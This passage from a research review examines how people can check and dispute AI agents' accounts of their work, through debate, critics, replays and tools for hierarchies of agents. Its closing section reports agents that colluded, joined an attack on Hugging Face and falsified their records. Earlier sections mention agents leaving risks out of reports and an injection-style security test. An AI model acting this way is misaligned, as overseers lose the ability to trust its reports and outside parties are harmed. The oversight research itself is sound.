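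People's stated confidence was also more accurate after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single advocate, so people who heard only one side would have scored better by answering "50%" every time.

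Debating each claim took about 11 minutes, so ten claims from an agent's account would take nearly two hours. Debate might suit one disputed claim with a lot at stake, but few people would use it on a whole account.

### When earlier debates helped

Earlier experiments had mixed results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that written arguments for a right and a wrong answer didn't help people answer questions about a text they hadn't read in full. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either. Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters, who could quote from a story that the judges couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing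 a single advocate, but when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, they did equally well with both. AI debaters clearly helped in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with a single advocate and 60% unaided. In the same paper's tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advocates made them less accurate. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also used AI judges, which were more accurate with debate than with a single advocate on every kind of task. Debate reliably beat the judge's unaided answers only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't.

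Debate has therefore helped most when the judge lacks the evidence and the debaters can quote it. The finance manager is nearly in that position because she could open the record but won't read all of it. But an agent's record is less reliable than a published story, and both debaters would repeat any errors in it.

Assistants may also be poor debaters without special training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to win debates with models trained to argue alone, which were paired to defend opposite answers. Judges were more accurate with the debaters, even when each side spoke only once and the two formats looked identical to the judge.

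### Critics that list faults

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that critiques code by attaching comments to quoted lines (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Paid reviewers inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced reviewers who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

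CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Reviewers who started from its comments, and could delete or add to them, wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone and made fewer false and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone. The code samples were short and came from a chatbot, so the study provides little evidence about agents that work across many files.

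A single critic may provide most of the benefit of a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models answer programming and logic problems and weaker models judge the answers. In one condition the strong model only defended its answer, and in another a critic also said whether it agreed. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as they did without it. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit.

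In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked the answer themselves much less often once they had a critic's opinion, and treated that opinion as testimony instead of verifying it. People may do the same. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, explanations made some participants less likely to open the evidence.

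The closest test on agents' records is *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026). AI critics examined the steps of customer-service and data-analysis agents, and three experienced data scientists graded the errors the critics reported in 225 runs. The graders agreed with the strongest critic about where the error was in about 88% of cases, and with its reasoning in about 65%. So about one in eight of its reports flagged a step with nothing wrong, and nearly a quarter flagged the right step but explained the error badly. Grading took 20 to 30 minutes per run. The graders saw only runs with at least one reported error, so the study can't show how many errors the critics missed.

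Research on the devil's advocate, a group member whose job is to challenge the prevailing view, suggests another benefit. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) explains that people often play this role weakly because they don't believe what they are saying, and that colleagues may dislike them for playing it. An AI system has neither problem. The paper cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under some conditions.

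In one study, 45 design students drafted a new website for reporting problems to a city, and then revised it. Students who received objections from an AI agent edited 1.9 of their ideas on average, compared with 0.5 for students who reviewed their work alone. But students who only had written instructions on how to think of objections edited 1.6, which wasn't significantly different from the agent's group. The researchers didn't measure whether the designs improved. Several students felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the agent, which the researchers consider a risk. A finance manager could likewise take a lack of objections from a weak critic as proof that the job went well.

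### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 accounts, 50 of which hide a serious fault. A critic flags 45 of those 50, a catch rate of 90%. It also flags 380 of the 950 sound accounts, a false-alarm rate of 40%. Of its 425 alarms, 45, or about 11%, are real.

The critic is still useful. Only 5 of the 575 accounts it doesn't flag hide a serious fault, which is under 1%, compared with 5% of all accounts. At ten minutes per account, checking only the flagged accounts takes 71 hours, while checking every account takes 167. But reviewers will find nothing serious in about nine out of ten flagged accounts, and they could tire of these false alarms as users tire of approval prompts. If they dismissed 40% of the real alarms, they would find only 27 of the 50 serious faults.

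OpenAI had a milder version of this problem. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed that the problem was serious in 24% of cases. Reviewers who didn't see a critique gave similarly poor ratings to about 6% of the "flawless" answers, so CriticGPT's reports did help identify bad answers, but about three in four were not confirmed as serious. The critique may also have influenced the second reviewer, in which case 24% is too high.

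The strongest critic in the *Counsel* study seems far more precise, but it was probably working on runs with many errors. Where errors are rare, a larger share of the same critic's alarms would be false, because it would have more sound steps to flag by mistake and fewer faulty ones to catch.

This problem is most extreme with adversarial summaries. Their writer has to accuse the agent every time, so all 1,000 accounts would come with a case against them, and the reader would learn nothing from the fact that there was one. She would have to judge whether each case was stronger than usual. Such summaries make more sense for a few accounts of drastic actions, such as permanent deletions, than for routine work.

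The company could tell the critic to be stricter, but this also loses real faults. The critic in the example has a sensitivity (d') of about 1.5. If its sensitivity stays the same, cutting false alarms to 10% of sound accounts also cuts its catch rate to 60%. The last column of the table shows a critic that has become better at telling faulty accounts from sound ones, with a d' of about 2.1:

| | Original critic | Stricter critic | Better critic |
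|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty accounts flagged, of 50 | 45 | 30 | 40 |
| Sound accounts flagged, of 950 | 380 | 95 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 11% | 24% | 30% |
| Time at ten minutes per alarm | 71 hours | 21 hours | 23 hours |

The stricter critic saves 50 hours but misses 15 additional serious faults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fault does, and for the tax records it would not be.

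### Citations, a limit on charges, and a right of reply

Requiring a critic to cite the record for every charge can make it better. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that compared each quote with the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and told judges to trust only the verified ones. Software could likewise discard any charge that cites a nonexistent log entry. This would remove charges about invented events but not misreadings of real steps, which made up many of the bad charges in the study by Pisupati and colleagues.

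Critics that cite the record can also reveal omissions, which ordinary claim links can't. For example, a critic can point out that the account leaves out the tax records and cite the entry where the agent deleted them. It still has to detect the omission, which AI judges often fail to do. Some charges, such as "the agent never checked for copies", have no entry to cite, so software would have to search the whole record to confirm them.

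A second remedy is to limit the number or length of charges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes early experiments in which a critic with no limit won by writing long replies, which the AI judge tended to favour. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. McAleese and colleagues found a similar trade-off, as critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. A critic allowed only three charges against an account might leave out the one that matters. Ranking charges by how much damage the fault could do would make that less likely.

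The third remedy lets an assistant defend the agent. If the critic says the agent never checked for copies, the assistant can link to the entry where it did, and the reviewer can settle the matter by reading two lines. That could make false alarms much quicker to dismiss. So far, replies have made no measurable difference to accuracy, either for the AI judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues or for the people in the two-turn debates. One sign that replies can matter is that, in a third of the mistakes judges made in the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge had stopped too early for the debaters to answer the judge's final reasoning.

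The order of speaking also needs care. Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time because earlier work found that judges may favour whoever speaks second. If the defence always speaks last, it might win arguments it should lose.

Jiang and colleagues propose a gentler exchange, in which two assistants that disagree look for the exact point of disagreement, and either can change its mind. For the storage job, that point might be whether a folder that nobody has opened for 90 days is still needed. The finance manager can answer this better than either assistant. On expert-level questions with AI judges, this method led to 62.1% correct answers, compared with 49.2% for debate. It assumes that both assistants are honest. They can also agree on the wrong answer, and then no dispute would alert the reader to the mistake.

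### Two answers are simpler than an agent's account

None of the human experiments described above tested debates or adversarial summaries of long agent records. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to make agents safer, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and states that it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in real use.

The debate experiments used questions with one right answer and one wrong answer, so one side always had a real error to attack. But in an agent's account such as "Removed 400 unused folders, saving 18%", every figure may be correct even though the job was a disaster, so both debaters could be telling the truth. And if only 5% of accounts contain a serious hidden fault, an assistant told to attack them all will usually have to exaggerate or invent one.

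The length of the record could matter just as much. The stories in the experiment by Khan and colleagues had a median of about 7,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which a debater can take in at once. The record of a job that ran for a day can be far longer, and the honest debater may not find the passage it needs. Even in the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran on short stories, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the cases where the judge was wrong.

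It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the arguing, because neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues had a group that read the same facts without the arguments. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, quotes from sources helped raters, but two opposed traces did not.

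## How can a reader dispute an account, and does disputing it improve the result?

Even if a critic or a second assistant convinces the finance manager that the storage account is misleading, nothing changes until she can object and someone acts on her objection. Most research on objecting to AI systems concerns people affected by a decision, such as rejected loan applicants. Researchers disagree about what a right to object should include.

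### What makes a decision or an account contestable

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) gives the broadest definition, calling an AI system contestable if it is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, starting with its design. The paper collects five features from earlier literature: limits on what the system can do alone, controls for correcting or overriding it, explanations, a way to request human review, and information that outsiders can use to examine it. Besides an explanation, a reviewer therefore needs the authority to change a decision and more information than the AI supplied.

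Huang and Grote, whose narrower definition covers only the information people receive, point out that the burden of proof falls on the person who objects and that common explanations give her little help. For example, telling an applicant "You would have got the loan if your income were $5,000 higher" does little to help her discover that the bank has the wrong income on file. They suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions.

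*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* is stricter about what counts as good grounds for a dispute. An explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chances. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong about some people like her, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about her. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence as strong enough: that equally good models disagree, that a recorded fact about her is false, or that the decision ignored a fact that overrides the rest. In the storage job, a wrong date of last use would be a false fact, and the tax records would be an ignored fact that overrides the rest.

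The definitions differ on whether the manager can dispute the rule itself. She may think 90 days is too short even if every recorded fact is correct. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* excludes such objections because it judges decisions by the decision-maker's own principles. Alfrink and colleagues include them, and their broader view suits agents better, since an agent often chooses the rule without anyone approving it. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed responses to a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics and also found disagreement about what contestability is, although respondents saw it as a protection for individuals.

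Who is objecting also matters. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes expert users, who work with a system and give it feedback, from people who need to appeal against its decisions. The finance manager oversees the agent, so she can open its record and perhaps run it again. A supplier whose invoice the agent refused to pay would probably see only the refusal. He would need an explanation and someone to appeal to, and the company might have good reasons not to show him its logs.

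### Six things an interface can let a reader do

An interface for disputing the storage account could let the manager do six things in order:

1. Ask for the record behind the word "unused".
2. Mark that claim as disputed and give a reason, which other readers can see.
3. Change an assumption, for instance from 90 days to two years.
4. Re-run the agent from the step where it chose which folders to delete, using a copy of the files.
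5. See what changed, for instance that the list has shrunk from 400 folders to 130 and no longer includes the tax folder.
6. Have the correction reach later accounts, so that next month's report doesn't use the 90-day rule again.

Alfrink and colleagues recommend keeping the model's state, inputs and decision rules from the time of a decision so that it can be reproduced. Marking a claim as disputed achieves little unless someone other than the agent rules on the dispute, because the agent may repeat the reasoning that caused the mistake. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reports that people consider appeals fairer when a new decision-maker hears them.

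The manager also has to put her objection into words, which is harder than sensing that something is wrong. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on illegal social media posts, even showing people arguments for and against several legal provisions did not reliably improve the reasons they wrote.

HANSEL lets a reader correct an answer on the evidence page, but this fixes only that answer. If the false statement stays in the agent's handoff summary, the agent will continue to work from it. Software could store each correction with the claim it corrects and flag every later account that repeats the claim.

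### Re-running a step to test a stated reason

Suppose the agent says it deleted a folder because nobody had opened it for 90 days. The manager can't test that reason from the log alone, but she can test it in a copy of the files by changing the folder's last-opened date to yesterday and letting the agent continue from that point. If it still deletes the folder, the stated reason is doubtful. If it keeps the folder, the date made a difference.

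Reading logs is also an unreliable way to explain failures. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 failed runs in which earlier annotators had labeled the step at fault, and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own possible mistakes. The researchers therefore treat an explanation of a failure as a hypothesis, which their system tests by editing the suspect instruction or plan, keeping everything before it, and re-running the rest. This turned 18 to 28% of failed runs into successes with one team of agents, and 49% with another team on different problems. The re-runs confirmed or refuted 30 to 60% of the hypotheses and left the rest unsettled.

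If the agent deletes the folder whatever the date, the date may still have been a real reason, because the folder might also have been labelled "temporary" and either fact might have been enough. A successful repair doesn't identify the original mistake either. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each fix the same run. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) makes the similar point that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that did most to cause it.

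Re-running can also be slow because changing one step means running every later step again (*CausalFlow*, 2026). Testing an early decision in a day-long job could take most of another day.

### Why one re-run proves little

A language model may act differently each time it runs, so a better result after an edit may be luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often this happens. They used a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents paid compensation for late deliveries, recalled products and recorded damaged stock. Thirteen AI models each examined 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action for each. Software restored the state before that action, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. The score was

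repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The second term is a control that shows how often the agent would have recovered anyway. When the researchers re-ran the failed runs unchanged from a random step, 27.7% of the re-runs succeeded, even though they had already discarded runs that often recovered when restarted from their first irreversible action. So if someone edits a step, re-runs once and gets the right answer, the edit may not be the reason.

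In one of the runs, the agent failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the models rewrote the email, and each rewrite succeeded in four or five of five re-runs, compared with one for the agent's original email. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of its five re-runs succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund. With one re-run and no comparison, the manager could easily mistake a harmful edit for a useful one.

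To test a stated reason, the manager should likewise re-run the agent several times with the changed date and several times with the original one. If it deletes the folder nine times out of ten either way, the date probably didn't matter. If it deletes the folder nine times with the original date but only once with the changed one, the date did matter. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) similarly measures how much changing one step shifts the distribution of outcomes.

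### Actions that nobody can undo

Canale and Soulis could restore any earlier state because their shop was a simulation, and their software checked that re-runs reproduced every recorded result exactly. A company's file system is harder to restore. Without a snapshot of the files, a re-run agent would find the folders already gone. A re-run on the live system could also pay a supplier twice.

It is better to object to an irreversible action before the agent takes it. In a second experiment, Canale and Soulis showed five AI supervisors each irreversible action before it happened, without saying whether the run would fail. Each supervisor could replace one action per run. They stepped in on 59 to 62 of the 62 runs that were going to fail, and on only one to eight of the 25 that were going to succeed. But they were much worse at choosing an action that fixed the problem than at noticing it,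 and their interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points.

One of the supervisors, GPT-6.1 Sol, gained 31 points as a live supervisor and 45 points on the same runs when it was shown each run in full and told that the run had failed. Like the live supervisor, the finance manager has to judge without knowing whether the job went wrong.

### Editing an agent's messages

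*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) introduces AGDebugger, which lets developers rewrite a message one agent sent to another and continue the run from there. It saves the state of every agent before each message, including the address of the web page an agent was viewing and how far down the agent had scrolled. A reset restores this state only approximately, and can't recall an email that has been sent. Each edit starts a new column in a diagram of the run, so a developer can see where the versions diverge.

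In the first of the study's two parts, six people with computer science backgrounds each looked for errors in two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a version that could not reset or edit messages. They described the errors equally well with both, but five of the six preferred AGDebugger. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit.

In the second part, eight other people had a list of the known errors and 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer. Two succeeded. One of them got an agent team to find a baseball statistic it had failed to find before by telling it to sort a table first. The participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, although most had not fixed the run.

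Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. Later edits often had little visible effect, possibly because the agents paid more attention to the many earlier messages. Several participants couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, and one resorted to capital letters. The study had few participants and no comparison group in its second part, so it can't show how much the tool helps. Today's agents may follow edited instructions better, but the participants had technical experience and knew what had gone wrong, so the finance manager would probably find the tool harder to use.

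### Letting people change an agent's plan

The largest test of user control is by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They had 248 people use an agent based on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than today's, for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some people could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was right:

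| | No control | Correct actions | Edit the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan, faulty action) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Alarm setting (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Control helped when there was an error and people were able to correct it. The plan for the currency task put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one, and only people who could edit the plan had a chance of correcting this. In the trip task, the agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary, which people could override only while it was working. But people who edited the sound plan for the alarm task often made it worse. Across all six tasks, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

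People were also bad at judging which plans needed fixing. The 127 people who couldn't edit the plan distrusted the three faulty plans about as often as the three sound ones, roughly 13% of the time, so their sensitivity (d') was close to zero. One of the faulty plans usually led to the right result anyway, so trusting it was not always a mistake. Being able to edit the plan did not make people's trust more accurate, and it made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

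Disputes can therefore make accounts worse as well as better. Suppose that 10 of 100 accounts are wrong, and readers dispute five of those and nine of the correct ones. If these disputes fix 40% of the wrong accounts they target and introduce errors into 20% of the correct ones, about two accounts get better and about two get worse. The company can reduce the harm by having a second person confirm each correction before it takes effect. Showing readers better evidence will also lead them to dispute fewer correct accounts.

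### Arguments that a reader can edit

An interface can also show the case for a conclusion as a graph of arguments, which the reader can add to, weaken or attack. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a language model writes the arguments and ordinary software calculates which conclusion they support. Such a system might recommend a medicine because a patient's symptoms match a condition that the medicine treats. If a doctor adds a reason for the patient to avoid it, the software recalculates and may recommend an alternative.

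Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, set out the mathematics. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower. In one standard version, with at most one argument on each side, the software first calculates the balance a = support − attack. The strength of a conclusion with base score b is then

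b + (1 − b) × a, if a is positive
b + b × a, if a is negative

Suppose "delete this folder" has a base score of 0.5, and "nobody has opened it for 90 days" supports it with a strength of 0.8. The conclusion then has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The manager adds an attacking argument, "it holds the only copy of the tax records", with a strength of 0.9. Support minus attack is now 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the conclusion falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so a system that acts only above 0.5 would keep the folder.

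Editing the argument graph works as a way to dispute a decision only if the decision is calculated from the graph. If the agent deleted the folder for other reasons and an assistant drew the graph afterwards, editing it changes only the explanation, and the manager would have to re-run the agent to learn what it would have done. Yin and colleagues also show how to adjust the weights of the links between arguments until a conclusion reaches a desired strength. Their method worked on artificial graphs, but it could reach a wrong conclusion as easily as a right one.

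A correction to a shared set of arguments can carry over to later cases. In a case study in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), the researchers contested a system's treatment recommendations for one patient by adjusting the base scores for a radiotherapy option and clarifying two descriptions related to surgery. This corrected that patient's recommendations and substantially improved the system's overall performance. However, the researchers had reference answers showing which treatments to recommend, and they deliberately chose a version of the system with room to improve.

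Little research has tested whether people can make such corrections. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), eight physicians assessed explanations of this kind for ten real patients, rather than finding and correcting bad arguments. Vasileiou and colleagues list open questions, including whether checking and correcting the arguments takes longer than working alone and whether the resulting decisions contain fewer errors.

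### People value a right to object even if it changes nothing

There is much stronger evidence that people want to be able to object. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers chose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. They were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system if applicants could have a person re-review a rejection, and about 29 points more likely if it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants rather than 30%.

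People valued an appeal almost equally across the tested range of error rates, with any change probably smaller than three points. If they valued it only because it corrects mistakes, it should have been worth more to them when the system made more mistakes. But the descriptions didn't say how well the re-review worked, so some people may have assumed it would rarely help. The experiment also measured stated preferences, and nobody actually appealed.

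Wang and colleagues summarise earlier studies with similar findings. People judged a process fairer when they could express their views, even when it was too late to affect the decision. People were also far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much.

A company could therefore add a "dispute this claim" button that rarely corrects anything, and users would probably still like it. To test the button, researchers would have to plant errors in accounts, then count how many are corrected because readers dispute them and how often an objection to a true claim makes the account wrong.

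## Do these findings carry over to large hierarchies of agents?

Most of the evidence on checking agents' work comes from small jobs. The web agents that Zhang and colleagues analysed for HANSEL took about 12 steps per run, and the Magentic-UI studies used a single browsing agent. Both teams chose questions with known answers, and their participants could redo the work themselves, for example by looking up the price of an aquarium ticket.

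The few studies of bigger jobs measured other things. The Atlas study used much longer runs but recorded only people's impressions. Epperson et al. and Ma et al. studied teams of agents, but on runs that had already failed.

Even a single agent can be hard to oversee. Eight of the twelve people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later, and one expected such reviews to be difficult at scale. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct output, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. They often missed the silent defects yet felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had.

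### What changes when agents direct other agents

Suppose the finance manager's company extends the storage cleanup to every department. A coordinating agent directs one agent per department, each department agent directs one agent per shared drive, and each drive agent directs workers that delete folders. The workers delete 12,000 folders in total, and the manager still receives one short account.

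A link in that account may lead only to another agent's summary. She clicks on "saving 18%" and finds the department agents' reports, whose figures add up to 18%. Those reports cite the drive agents' reports, which cite the workers' reports. Every link works and every cited passage supports the claim that links to it, so link precision is 100%, but she still hasn't seen a storage bill that would confirm the saving.

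A person also can't check 12,000 deletions by redoing them. Many Magentic-UI participants redid the task in their own browser, so the study's 54% catch rate is probably higher than it would be in a hierarchy.

The manager also doesn't know which questions to ask. Because she knows the tax folder, she might notice that the tax records are missing, but she knows nothing about the engineers' test data or the lawyers' old contracts. She could list requirements before the job starts, but the list would cover only the risks she had thought of.

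### How problems get lost between layers

Suppose a worker comes across a folder that holds the only copy of some contracts. The manager learns of this only if the worker mentions it and the drive agent, the department agent and the coordinating agent each pass it on. If each of these four layers does so 90% of the time, independently of the others, the problem reaches her 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66% of the time. In general, a problem survives n layers with probability pⁿ, where p is the chance that one layer passes it on:

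| Chance that each layer passes it on | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 41% |

This loss limits what any interface at the top can achieve. If the manager notices 54% of the problems that reach her, she notices about 35% of all problems. Even if a better interface raised the first figure to 80%, she would notice only 52% of all problems.

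The 90% figure is invented, and real losses would be uneven. Suppose half the problems are obvious and every layer passes them all on, but each layer passes on only 80% of the subtle ones it receives. A single layer still passes on 90% on average, and 70% of all problems now reach the top, but only 41% of the subtle ones do. The contracts would probably be among the subtle ones, since a folder that nobody has opened for 90 days looks like any other.

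The 90% figure may be too high. In the module-shadowing experiment, most of the risks that agents noted while working were missing from those agents' own final reports, even before any other agent had summarised the work.

Layers are also useful because they filter out trivia. If each layer drops half of the unimportant remarks, about 6% of them reach the top. Telling the agents to pass everything on would get the warning about the contracts to the top, but it would be buried among thousands of other remarks.

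### Links that skip the layers

A claim in the top-level account could link straight to the raw record, no matter how many agents are in between. Clicking on "saving 18%" would open the bills. The manager could check a claim in one step, and a mistake that a department agent introduced would show up as a mismatch between the claim and the bills.

Such links don't help when a layer leaves out a problem, because the account then contains no claim about it. To catch these omissions, software has to send some events directly to the manager, such as every deletion of a file that has no other copy. If such a rule catches 80% of serious problems and its misses are unrelated to those of the agents, the share that reaches the manager rises from 66% to 93%.

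Both kinds of shortcut need a record with permanent addresses. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates them by numbering the lines of an agent's log when it loads the log. A language model then reads the log in overlapping sections and draws a graph of the agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and people involved. The software keeps the line numbers when it merges the sections, so a reader can click on any part of the graph to see the lines behind it. She can check everything in the graph, but not whether the model left something out. The paper is a demonstration and includes no user study.

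In a hierarchy, every agent that writes a summary would also have to copy the addresses upwards. A claim about 12,000 folders can't include 12,000 links, so it needs a link to a stored calculation, like the ones in the chatbot that Law and colleagues built. The company must store the raw record where the agents can't change it and keep it for as long as someone might dispute the account, which could be much longer than Claude Code's default of 30 days. The reader also needs permission to open the record, and a finance manager may have no right to read personnel files.

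### Tools for records of many agents

*AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is one of several tools that go beyond displays of a single run. It draws two connected graphs, one of the agents' actions in order and one of the agents, tools and memory stores involved. The paper demonstrates it on six agents that analyse an online shop's sales. A main agent manages a report agent, which manages four analysts. The evaluation measured security. Software attacked each action in turn with text designed to override the model's safety rules, and counted how often this produced seriously unsafe output. The paper doesn't address whether the graphs help a person find mistakes.

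AgentTrails can line up several runs of the same task in one graph, with heavier lines for steps that more runs share. In Wu and colleagues' example, three agent runs analyse the same cancer data. The highest-scoring run follows a direct path, and the others make detours. If 40 workers cleaned similar drives and one skipped the check for other copies, its path would stand out. But if all 40 used the 90-day rule, the shared mistake would look like normal practice, just as agreement between two assistants can hide an error that both made. Wu and colleagues have not assessed how well the method works for very long runs or large collections.

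DiLLS, which summarises why a team of agents failed, is the only one of these tools with a user study. Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator plans the work and directs four other agents. The top level of DiLLS shows each plan, why it broke down, and which steps the agents completed, failed or never started. Lower levels show the individual operations and the raw log.

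Twelve developers each spent up to 20 minutes on one failed run with DiLLS and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary log:

| | Ordinary log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three reviewers of a run reported | 20% | 58% |

The gains were clearest for unworkable plans and for skipped steps, which an ordinary trace doesn't list. But every run ended in a wrong result, so the study couldn't measure false alarms or show whether DiLLS makes people suspicious of a run that looks fine. Sheng and colleagues also had no reference list of true failures, so some of the extra reports may be mistaken.

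The higher agreement between reviewers could mean that they saw the real problems more clearly, or that the same summary led them all to the same places. Some of the summary comes from the agents' own assessments of their progress. One participant opened the details and noticed that the agents had counted a step as progress although it only found a web address they already had.

### How three people investigated 1,200 agents

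In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to establish what had happened. They had six days at OpenAI's offices.

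The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 400 tokens a minute would need about 27 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as their assistant, with roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The assistants often directed trees of other agents, so the investigators were often reading one hierarchy's accounts of another.

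The investigators searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people. For each kind, the model went through the transcripts in pieces, listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other assistants read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators read these reports where they had time, along with many of the agents' messages and selected passages of the transcripts. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches.

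METR also tested whether the record was complete. It drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and had an assistant look for the action that had written each one. The assistant found the exact action for 93 messages and probably the right agent for six more. METR concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the messages, although with a sample of 100 the true share could be slightly lower. Because the messages are a separate source from the transcripts, the test can reveal missing transcripts without anyone having to guess what is missing.

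OpenAI's first collection held about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. For 15 sampled messages about the attack, the assistant could find the writer of only three. OpenAI found six with a closer search, and a larger check suggested that the collection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some from the first set. With these, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. An account based on the first collection could have linked every claim to a genuine transcript and still left out most of the attack.

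The finance manager could use the method by drawing 100 of the 12,000 deleted folders at random and tracing the reason for each deletion. This would be much more likely to catch a common fault than a single serious mistake. If 1% of the deletions were mistakes, she would have a 63% chance of drawing at least one. If the only mistake was the folder of contracts, her chance of drawing it would be under 1%.

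The investigators could not check much of what their assistants wrote. The reports ran to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators had no time to read and use much of the final analysis. One assistant left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors, though some took a while, and expect that others remain.

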